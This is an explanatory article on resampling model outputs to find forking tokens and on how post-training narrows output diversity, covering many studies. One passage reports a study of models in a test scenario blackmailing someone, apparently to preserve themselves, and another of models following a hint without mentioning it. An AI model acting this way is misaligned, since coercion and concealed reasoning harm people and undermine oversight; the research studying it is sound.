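A response is only one of many texts the model could have produced from the same prompt. Suppose someone asks who the British head of state is, and the model starts by stating the current year. It gives "2021" a probability of 0.6 and "2024" 0.4. If it samples "2021", it will probably go on to name Queen Elizabeth, and if it samples "2024", it will probably name King Charles. A reader who sees only the "2021" response can't tell that the model would have started with "2024" in about four runs out of ten.

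The probabilities at the end of the response don't show this either, because written reasoning settles the answer before the model gives it. Once the text contains "The current year is 2021", the name "Elizabeth" is nearly certain, no matter how likely that sentence was. Semantic entropy, which compares complete answers, would show that two answers are possible but not where the responses diverge. To find that point, a researcher can cut the response at a chosen token and generate many new continuations from there, which is called resampling.

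### Forking Paths Analysis

The head-of-state example comes from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024), which uses resampling to search systematically for forking tokens. A token is a forking token if replacing it with another probable token changes the outcome of the response.

The model first generates one response, the base path, by greedy decoding. At every position, the researchers keep up to ten of the most probable tokens, each with a probability of at least 5 percent. They append each token to the part of the base path before that position and have the model finish the response 30 times. A second language model then extracts the outcome of every finished response, such as the letter chosen in a multiple-choice question.

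For each token w at position t, this gives an outcome distribution o(t, w), the probability of each outcome after that token. Weighting these distributions by the token probabilities gives the outcome distribution for the position as a whole:

o(t) = Σ p(w | text before t) · o(t, w).

Suppose the model writes "2021" with probability 0.6 and "2024" with probability 0.4. If 90 percent of the continuations after "2021" end with Queen Elizabeth, but only 5 percent of those after "2024" do, then the probability of that outcome before the year is written is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56. Once "2021" is in the text, the probability rises to 0.90, so a plot of the outcome distribution along the response would show a jump at that point.

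Bigelow and colleagues use two statistical tests to find forks. The first, change-point detection, reduces each outcome distribution to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the response. It then fits straight segments to the resulting curve and estimates where one segment ends and the next begins. Because the test tracks only this distance, it can miss some forks. If two answers are equally likely at the start, a shift from 90 percent for one to 90 percent for the other leaves the distance unchanged.

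Change-point detection also covers only jumps that the base path went through. Survival analysis covers the branches it did not take. At each position, the hazard h(t) is the total probability of the alternative tokens that would shift the outcome distribution by more than a set threshold. The survival rate is the chance of getting through the whole response without drawing any such token:

S = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(T)).

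Twenty positions with a hazard of 5 percent each would give a survival rate of 0.36. (The paper prints the formula as 1 minus the product of the hazards. This looks like a slip, because that quantity would rise along the response, while the paper describes survival as falling.)

### Where GPT-3.5's answers forked

Bigelow and colleagues applied both tests to a version of GPT-3.5, with about 30 prompts from each of seven tasks. The table lists the share of responses with at least one change point (at 90 percent confidence) and the mean survival rate. With two possible answers, the survival threshold corresponds to a shift of about 42 percentage points from one answer to the other.

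| Task | What the model had to do | Responses with a change point | Mean survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Track whether a coin is heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice word problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k | Solve grade-school word problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
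| HotpotQA | Combine several facts to answer a question | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two given endings | 7% | 0.27 |

Forks were common, but many responses had none. Some forks were also unsurprising. In LastLetter, the outcome often stayed uncertain until the model wrote the answer, so the change point only marks where the answer appears.

The survival rates are harder to trust than the change points. In CoinFlip, most outcome distributions were flat and close to certain from the first token, yet the mean survival rate was only 0.20. The outcome distribution averages over the likely alternatives, so it could not have been so certain at the start if those alternatives often led to the other answer.

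The clearest example is a HotpotQA question about an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For about the first 33 tokens, the most likely outcome was Robin Tunney, the correct answer. At token 34, the base path named Mia Sara, who was born on that day in 1967, and the outcome distribution shifted almost entirely to her. When the researchers replaced "Mia" with "Robin" at that position, the continuations led to completely different outcomes. The final answer had a probability of about 40 percent at the first token and nearly 100 percent at the last. Asking the model for its confidence at the end didn't reveal the earlier uncertainty, since it also gave a figure close to 100 percent for Mia Sara.

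In a physics question, the fork came at the first digit of the answer. The model had just written an equation that works out to 8.9, the correct answer, but then gave "9" a probability of 54 percent and "8" only 29 percent, and the response ended up with 9.8. Other forks occurred at tokens that carry almost no meaning. In one GSM8k problem, the most likely final answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by". Both were wrong, although the correct answer, 21, had been the most likely outcome at the start and disappeared partway through.

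*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three similar cases from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, in which the top token was a comma, a full stop or the word "The". Each time, greedy decoding then left out part of the problem, such as the host of a birthday party, while the second- or third-ranked token led to the right answer. The paper presents these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

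### What resampling costs

Forking Paths Analysis used about a million tokens per base path, which cost roughly $2 with GPT-3.5, and the whole study cost about $500. Bigelow and colleagues found that 10 to 20 samples per token, instead of 30, gave similar numbers of change points.

Few samples make the curves noisy, however. If the true chance of an outcome is 50 percent, an estimate from 30 samples has a standard error of 9 percentage points. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated the analysis with many more samples. They used 100 MMLU questions and two 8-billion-parameter models, resampling Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token and a reasoning model at every sentence. Drawing 200 samples per branch took 1.77 billion tokens, and for two questions they drew up to 1,000 samples. The outcome distributions became smooth almost everywhere, with sharp changes only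 at the forks. The differences between repeated estimates shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, as pure sampling noise would. Small wiggles in a plot made from 30 samples are thus probably noise rather than sensitivity to individual words.

Between forks, neighbouring positions have nearly the same outcome distribution, so a researcher can pool their samples. With 30 samples at every token, pooling was about as accurate as taking seven times as many samples without it. It was slightly less accurate than the raw data around the largest forks, which are often the ones of most interest. Skipping positions also saves money, but resampling only every 16 tokens largely missed the forks.

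Binary search is another way to save samples. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes using it to find "pivotal tokens", which sharply change the chance of a correct answer. The search finds all of them only if that chance moves almost steadily in one direction over the response. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that it often doesn't. They estimated the chance of success from partial responses to competition mathematics problems, using 128 continuations for each estimate. The chance rose without substantial drops in only 15 to 45 percent of correct responses, depending on the model. In 20 percent of the correct responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B, and in none from Qwen3-32B, it stayed close to zero until a late guess produced the right answer.

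### Uncertain tokens and decisive tokens

A single pass through the model gives the entropy at every position, but high entropy doesn't reliably identify forks. Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, whereas a fork is a position where the choice of token changes what follows. Either can occur without the other, as these two invented positions from a solution show.

| Next token | Probability | Chance of ending with the right answer |
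|---|---|---|
| **High entropy (1.10), no effect** | | |
| So | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Thus | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Therefore | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| **Low entropy (0.20), large effect** | | |
| add | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| subtract | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At the first position, the model assigns nearly equal probability to three tokens that all mean the same thing. At the second, it assigns nearly all the probability to one token, but the unlikely alternative would ruin the solution.

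The second position also shows that "effect on the outcome" has two meanings. Replacing "add" with "subtract" lowers the chance of success by 90 points. But drawing "add" hardly changes anything, because the chance was already 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905 before the draw. In general, if a token has probability p,

chance after the token − chance before it = (1 − p) · (chance after the token − average chance after the alternatives).

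The last factor is at most 1 in size, so a token with 99 percent probability can change the chance of any outcome by no more than 1 percentage point.

In the GPT-3.5 study, the probability of the top token correlated only slightly with change points. The correlation was positive, so change points were not simply places where an unlikely word redirected the response. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared high-entropy tokens with tokens used to plan the solution. Most planning tokens had high entropy, but less than 10 percent of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens, and many of the rest only varied the phrasing. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) tested the effect of removing 200 candidate tokens and found that entropy did not predict which ones mattered. That result is exploratory because no individual token's effect remained statistically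 significant after correction for the number of tests.

The term "forking token" can be confusing because some researchers use it for every high-entropy token. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. They measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated for competition mathematics problems. Over half had an entropy below 0.01, and 20 percent were above 0.672. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however" and "suppose", while those with the lowest were mostly word endings and fragments of code or formulas.

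Wang and colleagues then used entropy to choose which tokens to train on in reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Qwen3-32B scored 56.7 percent on the AIME 2025 competition problems when trained on only the top 20 percent of tokens by entropy, compared with 45.6 percent when trained on all tokens. The gain was 4.8 points for the 14-billion-parameter model and less than 1 point for the 8-billion-parameter one. Training on the other 80 percent of tokens gave much worse results. High-entropy tokens are evidently useful for training as a group, but the experiment did not measure how a response would have continued if the model had chosen a different token at any particular point.

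In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured outcomes at individual tokens. They generated 64 continuations from every position in mathematical solutions by seven small models, which took 4,047 hours on A100 graphics processors. A cliff token is one after which the estimated chance of success drops by more than a set threshold, which ranges from about 18 to 24 percentage points depending on the noise in the estimate. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a second 7 instead of a 3 while factorising 1,092.

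To test whether cliff tokens matter, the researchers took incorrect solutions and generated new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff token. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, 60 percent of the continuations from before the cliff token succeeded, compared with 23 percent of those from after it. About a third of the solutions that contained a cliff token still reached the correct answer.

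Some of the cliffs are probably not real, though. In 9 to 48 percent of them, depending on the model, the model had given the token a probability above 99 percent. By the formula above, such a token can't lower the chance of success by more than 1 point, let alone 18. With hundreds of positions per solution and 64 samples at each, some estimates will drop that far by chance. Entropy can't identify the forks, but a near-zero value does rule out a large jump at that token.

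### Resampling sentences of reasoning

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so resampling at every token usually takes too much compute. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled at the start of each sentence instead. They chose ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. The responses averaged 144 sentences, and the researchers generated 100 continuations for each sentence.

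A resampled sentence may only paraphrase the original, in which case it reveals little about whether the original mattered. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only the continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original, and compared their final answers with those of continuations that included the original. By this measure, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step affected the final answer more than calculations and recalled facts did.

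A method that takes less compute gives a different result. If the researcher interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately, calculations appear to matter most, because the forced answer can only use what is already in the text. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first pursued the wrong answer of 20, and its chance of success fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it proposed converting the number to decimal first, and its chance of success rose sharply because this plan usually led to the correct answer of 19. Forcing an answer at that point missed the change because the model had not yet done the calculation.

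Removing a sentence once may also not be enough, because the model can express the same idea later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled repeatedly until an idea stopped reappearing, and called the number of rounds the idea's resilience. They applied this to a test scenario in which models blackmail someone, apparently to preserve themselves. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them completely had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. A stated motive can therefore have little influence on what the model does. However, the measure keeps only the continuations in which an idea never returns, and these may also differ from the others in other ways.

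Macar and colleagues also compared resampling with handwritten edits. Sentences they inserted by hand to discourage blackmail had almost no effect, and the model often ignored them. Sentences with a similar meaning taken from the model's own resamples had much larger effects. An edit that the model is unlikely to write itself can therefore make a step look unimportant when it isn't.

Some outcomes don't depend on a single decisive token, so a search for one would find little. In another experiment, a reasoning model answered multiple-choice questions that included a hint pointing to a wrong option. The researchers selected 40 responses that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied longer and longer portions of them into a prompt without the hint. The share of continuations ending in the hinted answer usually rose gradually over the whole response.

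### Starting with a different first token

The first token is a special case because every later token depends on it. Wang and Zhou (2024) studied it in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, when base models usually needed worked examples or instructions in the prompt to reason in steps. They gave models a question alone, took the ten most probable first tokens, and continued from each by greedy decoding.

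When the base model PaLM-2 Large was asked whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, greedy decoding produced the answer that the year was odd. The fourth-ranked first token led to the reply "1964, an even year", and the eighth-ranked one led to "Cage was born in 1964, an even year". Both replies give the year before the word "even".

To choose among the ten replies without knowing the answer, Wang and Zhou averaged the gap in probability between the top two tokens at each position in the final answer. The average gap was 0.95 and 0.98 for the replies that stated the year, and 0.12 for the greedy reply. Choosing the reply with the largest average gap raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy on GSM8K from 34.8 to 63.2 percent. It raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 9.9 to 25.1 percent, while sampling ten replies and taking the most common answer gave 12.9 percent.

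Ordinary sampling did worse because it seldom draws the first tokens that lead to step-by-step reasoning. The experiment shows that the models could reason this way without being told to, but it doesn't show that they would do so often. A researcher could easily miss such a fork and, after generating a few dozen ordinary replies, might conclude that the model couldn't solve these problems.

### Exploring branches by hand

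Researchers also explore branches interactively. Loom, a tool that a researcher known as Janus developed for GPT-3, generates continuations of a prompt, and the user sets their number and length. The user then picks one to continue from and repeats the process, so the text grows into a tree. Janus used Loom to write stories with base models and to build an intuition for how they behave.

*logitloom* (vgel, 2025) shows a tree of individual tokens with the probability and log-probability of each, whereas Loom branches into passages of text. The user sets the tree's depth, the maximum number of branches at each token, and a top-p limit that excludes unlikely tokens. Clicking a token extends the tree from there, and a button adds the path so far to the start of the model's reply, so the next run continues from that point. *logitloom* requires an API that provides log-probabilities and, for chat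 models, lets the user write the beginning of the reply. The trees grow quickly with depth. For example, three branches at each of ten tokens give 59,049 paths.

With such a tool, a researcher who finds a surprising answer can look through the response for positions with a plausible alternative token and see how the response continues from each alternative. A refusal might depend on the first word, for example, or a wrong sum on one digit. This takes minutes and can suggest where to concentrate samples in a systematic analysis.

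However, selecting branches by hand gives a poor idea of how common they are. A user who picks a token with a probability of 5 percent five times in a row gets a text that sampling would produce about 3 times in 10 million. The model can generate a striking passage found this way, and the product of the probabilities along the path indicates how rarely it would. To find out how often a kind of outcome occurs, the researcher still has to resample without selecting.

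### Did the model "consider" the alternatives?

When an interface lists "Robin" below "Mia", it shows that the model gave "Robin" a lower probability. Saying that the model considered Robin Tunney and rejected her goes beyond what the list shows. Bigelow and colleagues use similar language when they write of a model "considering two different outcomes" for a story and suggest that language models "truly decide what to say next on the fly".

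The listed probability shows only that, given exactly this text, sampling at temperature 1 without truncation would pick "Robin" in that share of runs. The word "rejected" is wrong in any case, because the network computes the distribution before the decoding procedure picks a token, so the computation is the same whichever token is picked.

The probability of one token also doesn't show what would come after it. "Robin" could be the start of another person's name. Resampling can show how the text might continue. *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) used an early form of it on sentence openings that allow more than one grammatical reading. It measured how strongly a model expected each reading by the share of sampled completions that fitted it, and found that the models often left several readings open.

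Resampling can't show whether the network compares those outcomes before it produces a token. The network might represent both actresses and weigh them against each other, or it might compute only which token is likely to come next, with the consequences following once a name is in the text. Both processes would produce the same samples. Bigelow and colleagues argue that forks at unexpected tokens suggest the second, since a model that had planned its answer should not change it because of a parenthesis. But such forks would also occur if the network had two partial plans that favoured slightly different wordings, and the randomly chosen token determined which plan it followed.

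Distinguishing these explanations requires looking at the network's activations, the internal values it computes at each position. If a researcher could read both answers from the activations before the fork, and shift the odds between them by changing those values, that would be good evidence that the network represents the alternatives. Bigelow and colleagues suggested testing whether activations can predict forks, but did not do so in the 2024 study.

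Bogdan and colleagues also studied their model's attention, the mechanism through which the computation at one position uses information from earlier ones. They blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much the distributions in later sentences changed. The results agreed modestly with those from resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. This agreement supports the view that the sentences found by resampling influence later reasoning directly.

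However, that evidence concerns sentences that are in the response. An unchosen token never enters the text, so later positions can't attend to it. They can still attend to the activations the network used to compute that token's probability, which may retain some information about the alternative. We can't tell from a list of log-probabilities whether the model later uses that information.

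## How does post-training change the distribution?

Post-training usually concentrates probability on fewer tokens, so repeated samples from the same prompt become more alike. An early example that influenced alignment researchers came from Janus, the developer of Loom, who in 2022 compared two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the post-trained text-davinci-002. Janus used an interface that coloured each token by its probability and listed the alternatives.

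### The davinci comparison

For the prompt "Are bugs real?", davinci produced varied continuations. At temperature 1, text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same answer every time, which was that the question has no single answer. Many of its tokens had a probability above 99 percent. The question "Are AIs real?" produced almost the same text. Janus called this mode collapse, the machine-learning term for a generative model producing only a few kinds of output.

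Training examples could explain a stock answer to controversial questions, but they are a less plausible explanation for a preference among random numbers. When the prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci's distribution was fairly even, with a slight preference for 42, whereas text-davinci-002's was heavily weighted toward 97. With other prompts, text-davinci-002's most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10 to 70 percent. When the prompt described the roll of a fair die, the highest number was the most likely. The only prompt Janus found that gave a fairly even distribution imitated a Python session.

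Janus also edited the answer about bugs and let the model continue from the edit at temperature 0. One edit added that some people believe in bugs because they naively mistake shadows for substance. The answer still ended, word for word, with the original closing sentence, which left the matter to the individual. Other edits led back to nearly the same ending. One finally produced a different conclusion, but most tokens still had high probabilities. Janus called these recurring endings attractors and found none in the base model, even at low temperature.

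Raising the sampling temperature did not restore the variety, as it should have if post-training had only lowered the model's effective temperature. At 1.4 the answers barely changed. At 1.9 they followed the usual template at first, but an improbable token soon made them incoherent. To see how this can happen, suppose the top token has a probability of 99.09 percent, one sensible alternative has 0.9 percent, and 50,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.01 percent equally.

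| Temperature | Top token | Sensible alternative | All unsuitable tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 93.8% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| 1.9 | 41.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |

The probability of the sensible alternative stays below 5 percent at every temperature, because there are so many unsuitable tokens that most of the probability the top token loses soon goes to them.

### The wrong explanation

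Janus attributed the collapse to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that score highly according to human preferences. Several sources then told Janus that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on samples that people rated highly. The base model was probably code-davinci-002 rather than davinci, and the two had similar random-number distributions.

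The correction did not change the measured probabilities, but it removed the evidence for the causal explanation. Comparing two released models does not show which training step made them differ, and here the developer had not fully described the steps.

In 2023 other researchers tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and did not find the strong preference for 97. Across four random-number prompts, two of them written as computer sessions, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the post-trained models. The researchers also repeated a test in which text-davinci-002 had kept cutting a story short by having the narrator leave. The narrator also left in six of ten continuations from the base model, davinci, but they sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which would make any model's output less varied.

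These researchers doubted that RLHF should cause more collapse than other fine-tuning, because it normally includes a penalty for moving away from the base model's distribution. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. But it does not guarantee variety. With reward r(y) for response y and penalty strength β, the best distribution the training can reach is

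p_new(y) ∝ p_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Suppose the base model gives the numbers 0 to 10 equal probability, 7 gets a reward 0.1 higher than the others, and β is 0.02. The exponential multiplies the weight of 7 by e^5, or about 148, which raises its probability to 94 percent. The reward also scores one response at a time, so it cannot favour an even spread over many responses.

Critics of the 2023 test objected that entropy at a single token can fail to detect what people mean by mode collapse. In an anecdote from OpenAI, researchers accidentally overtrained a model to write positive text, and its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. Such a story might still have many plausible next words at every point, so the entropy could look normal. Critics also reported that text-davinci-003 kept writing cheerful rhyming poems, while text-davinci-002 could easily vary its style. The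 experimenters agreed that mode collapse was real and hard to measure. Their results are good evidence against generalising from one model and a few prompts, but they don't show that RLHF preserves variety.

### Measuring the narrowing

A measure that covers whole responses avoids part of this problem. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, used the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. They derive it by treating all possible responses as a tree. If the responses to prompt x have total entropy H, they are as uncertain as exp(H) equally likely responses. A tree of depth N that splits into B branches at every step has B^N endpoints. Setting B^N equal to exp(H) gives

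B = exp(H(Y1 … YN | x) / N),

where Y1 … YN are the tokens of the response.

No one can list every possible response, so Yang and colleagues sampled 50 per prompt. For short responses, they computed the entropy at each position and averaged it over the tokens. For long ones, they replaced the entropy with the negative log-probability of the token that was actually drawn, which takes less memory. The estimate is then

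B ≈ exp((1/50) · Σ e(y)),

where e(y) is the average for response y, by either method. The replacement works because entropy is, by definition, the expected negative log-probability of a sampled token. Individual tokens fall above or below it, but the differences average out, and the variance of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Yang and colleagues recommend making the switch somewhere between 20 and 50 tokens.

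They sampled at temperature 1 with top-p at 0.9 and computed entropy after truncation, which gives lower figures than the full distribution would. In the weather example, where the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, truncating at 0.9 leaves two tokens and lowers the branching factor from about 2.5 to 1.9. Estimates from few samples are also too low because they miss rare responses. Ratios between a base model and its post-trained version are therefore more reliable than the absolute values. Raw values can't be meaningfully compared across model families because their tokenizers split text differently.

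The main experiments used Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, in base and post-trained versions and two sizes. The tasks were answering MMLU questions, writing text that avoids certain words, continuing news articles, continuing stories, and continuing strings of random tokens. Post-training typically reduced the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5. At the start of a response, it could fall from about 12 to 1.2. Over five tokens, those branching factors correspond to about 250,000 and 2.5 equally likely openings.

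Post-training had a larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt. The effect was weaker in OLMo-2, an openly documented model family, than in Llama. More information in the prompt did not always narrow the output. For example, in the task with forbidden words, forbidding more words could raise the branching factor.

### Why responses narrow as they go on

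The branching factor also tended to fall as a response went on, in both base and post-trained models, even when the prompt was a random string. Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a response with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then fell again in both kinds of model. The decline therefore seems to come from the model continuing its own text, while post-training lowers the starting level and makes the early decline steeper. One post-trained model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, did not clearly follow this pattern, but its branching factor was so close to 1 that noise could have affected the curve.

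Surprising information had a similar effect in a test with simulated agents. Each prompt contained a plan and a new message from the environment. The branching factor was higher after messages that invalidated part of the plan, such as news that a cart was blocking a warehouse robot's route, than after messages that everything was going well. The increase was smaller for heavily post-trained models.

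Yang and colleagues also compared Llama-based reasoning models, which DeepSeek had trained on reasoning text, with ordinary post-trained Llama models. On MMLU, the reasoning models had a lower branching factor at every matched length, so longer responses alone do not explain the difference.

They then cut responses from one of these reasoning models at the 25th or 200th token and sampled new continuations. Accuracy fell sharply, more so at the later cut, and they concluded that the model had committed to a path. But if the same model generates both parts of a response with the same settings, the complete responses have the same distribution as ordinary ones, and average accuracy shouldn't change. The drop suggests that something else differed, such as the sampling settings or the choice of responses to cut, so the experiment is weak evidence for commitment.

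### Decoding settings matter less after post-training

When one token has nearly all the probability, temperature and truncation have little effect on which token is sampled. Yang and colleagues tested this with 200 science and mathematics questions from MMLU. The models reasoned in writing before answering, and the researchers averaged accuracy over 64 trials.

| Model | Accuracy at temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 | Accuracy at temperature 1, no truncation | Relative drop |
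|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10.0% |

In both pairs, the post-trained model lost less accuracy than the base model. But the drop of almost 20 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contradicts the paper's summary that decoding settings change the performance of post-trained models by less than 10 percent. A developer who uses a small post-trained model still has to choose decoding settings with care.

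The branching factor also predicted variation between repeated runs less well than Yang and colleagues suggest. Two DeepSeek models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, both had a branching factor of 1.23, but the standard deviation of their scores from single answers was 27.1 for the smaller model and 14.3 for the larger. Model size also matters, perhaps because a larger model is more often right.

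### Which stage of training narrows the output

The davinci question was so hard to settle because few developers release the intermediate versions of their models. OLMo-2's intermediate versions are public. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning on example responses reduced the branching factor for stories by 42.3 percent, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) reduced it by 20.5 percent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, at 25.6 percent compared with 14.9 percent for fine-tuning.

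In another openly released set of models, fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or a standard form of RLHF then lowered it to 2.17. A version of DPO that kept collecting new comparisons during training preserved more variety. Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning can therefore cause most of the narrowing, which fits the corrected account of text-davinci-002.

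The branching factor doesn't show whether responses differ in meaning, so in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared sampled responses directly. They used 7-billion-parameter models from the Olmo 3 family and generated 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks, at a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95. They measured diversity as the average distance between the responses' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

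The "Think" models learned to reason from text written by two other reasoning models, and the "Instruct" models learned from a broader set of sources. Both went through fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The "RL-Zero" models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives each stage's change in diversity as a percentage of the base model's level.

| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
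|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss of variety happened in fine-tuning, probably because the training examples came from only two models. The Instruct line lost less in fine-tuning and more in DPO. Instruct fine-tuning started from the already collapsed Think model, so its broader data seems to have restored some of the variety. Reinforcement learning alone reduced variety little, but it also brought smaller gains in accuracy. RL-Zero models solved 50 to 61 percent of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 93 percent for Think and 80 percent for Instruct.

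Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct responses only. On HumanEval programming problems, less than 10 percent of the loss remained, so most of it had come from removing errors. On a test of following instructions, 83 percent remained. The narrowing of correct answers also makes sampling several answers less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points but the Think model's by only 0.4, partly because the Think model had few errors left to correct.

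Post-training can make a model's wording more varied while making its outputs more alike in meaning. In story writing, a measure of lexical variety rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Skipping the written reasoning made almost no difference to diversity in most tasks, which suggests that the narrowing comes from the trained weights rather than the reasoning format.

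### Random numbers, games and poems

Random choice is a convenient test because the right distribution is known. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters for a random integer from 0 to 10. They collected 1,500 answers from each base model and from each of four post-trained versions. The base models already slightly favoured 7, but the post-trained versions were about ten or more times further from uniform by a chi-square measure. The version with only supervised fine-tuning was the closest of the four. The larger models did worse than the smaller ones.

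West and Potts then raised the temperature of the 8-billion-parameter post-trained models until their next-token entropy at least matched the base model's. The post-trained models were still less uniform than the base model. Much of the extra entropy came from tokens that were not valid answers, as in the davinci experiment at temperature 1.9.

Asking for ten random numbers at once gave more even overall frequencies, but the post-trained models did so partly by avoiding repeats. Ten independent draws from eleven numbers most often contain three repeats. Three was also the most common number of repeats for the base models, but for all the post-trained models it was zero.

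The same predictability made post-trained models easier to beat in games that reward random play. In rock paper scissors, West and Potts set each model against a program that read its next-token probabilities and played the best counter to its most likely move. A random player would win as often as it lost. The 70-billion-parameter base model's loss rate was 15 percentage points higher than its win rate, and the gap for Meta's post-trained version was 50 points. In a hiding game against a similar opponent, the base model escaped 75.5 percent of the time and the post-trained one 31.0 percent. The post-trained models' moves became more predictable after a win or tie than after a loss.

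The evidence on creativity is more limited. The 70-billion-parameter base model and two post-trained versions each wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics, and people compared them. A base-model poem ranked first for originality on every topic but never for pleasantness. The judges' overall preferences correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. If the ratings used in post-training follow the same pattern, they would favour pleasant, predictable writing, but 60 poems are too few to be sure.

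Counting samples leaves some doubt about whether the bias comes from the model or the decoding settings. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, avoided this by computing the probability of each answer directly. For every integer in the range, he multiplied the probabilities of its tokens and the probability that the answer ends there, and added up the spellings with and without a leading space. Without the ending term, the probability of "1" would include answers that continue to "17". He then measured the distance from a uniform distribution,

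D = ½ · Σ |P(n) − 1/N|,

where N is the size of the range. D is 0 for a perfectly even distribution and 0.967 if one number out of 30 has all the probability.

Ansari compared base and post-trained versions of 15 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. The output distributions of all 15 became less uniform after post-training. The table shows some of the results when the models were asked for a number between 1 and 30.

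| Model | Distance, base | Distance, post-trained | Favourite, base | Favourite, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

After post-training, Gemma's probability for 17 rose from 3 percent to 99.96 percent. Qwen3-1.7B's fell from 18 percent to 0.04 percent, with 99.3 percent on 15. The base model's most likely answer poorly predicted the post-trained model's, as Janus had also observed. Top-p sampling at 0.95 changed the distance by a median of only 0.035, so nearly all of the concentration was in the models' own distributions.

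Some new patterns did recur across models. For numbers from 1 to 100, base models gave multiples of 10 about as much probability as a uniform distribution would, but post-trained models almost never chose them. Post-trained models also almost never chose the lowest and highest numbers, which base models already chose less often than others. Ansari suggests that post-training data may reflect people's habit of picking numbers that look random, but he could not test this because the data are not public.

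His method can mislead if a model rarely answers with a bare number. The base version of Mistral-7B looked almost perfectly uniform, with a distance of 0.061, but only 2.7 percent of its probability was on valid answers, so he excluded it. The comparison also rests mainly on one request, and he prompted the base models with two worked examples but the post-trained models in a chat format. He ran the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off.

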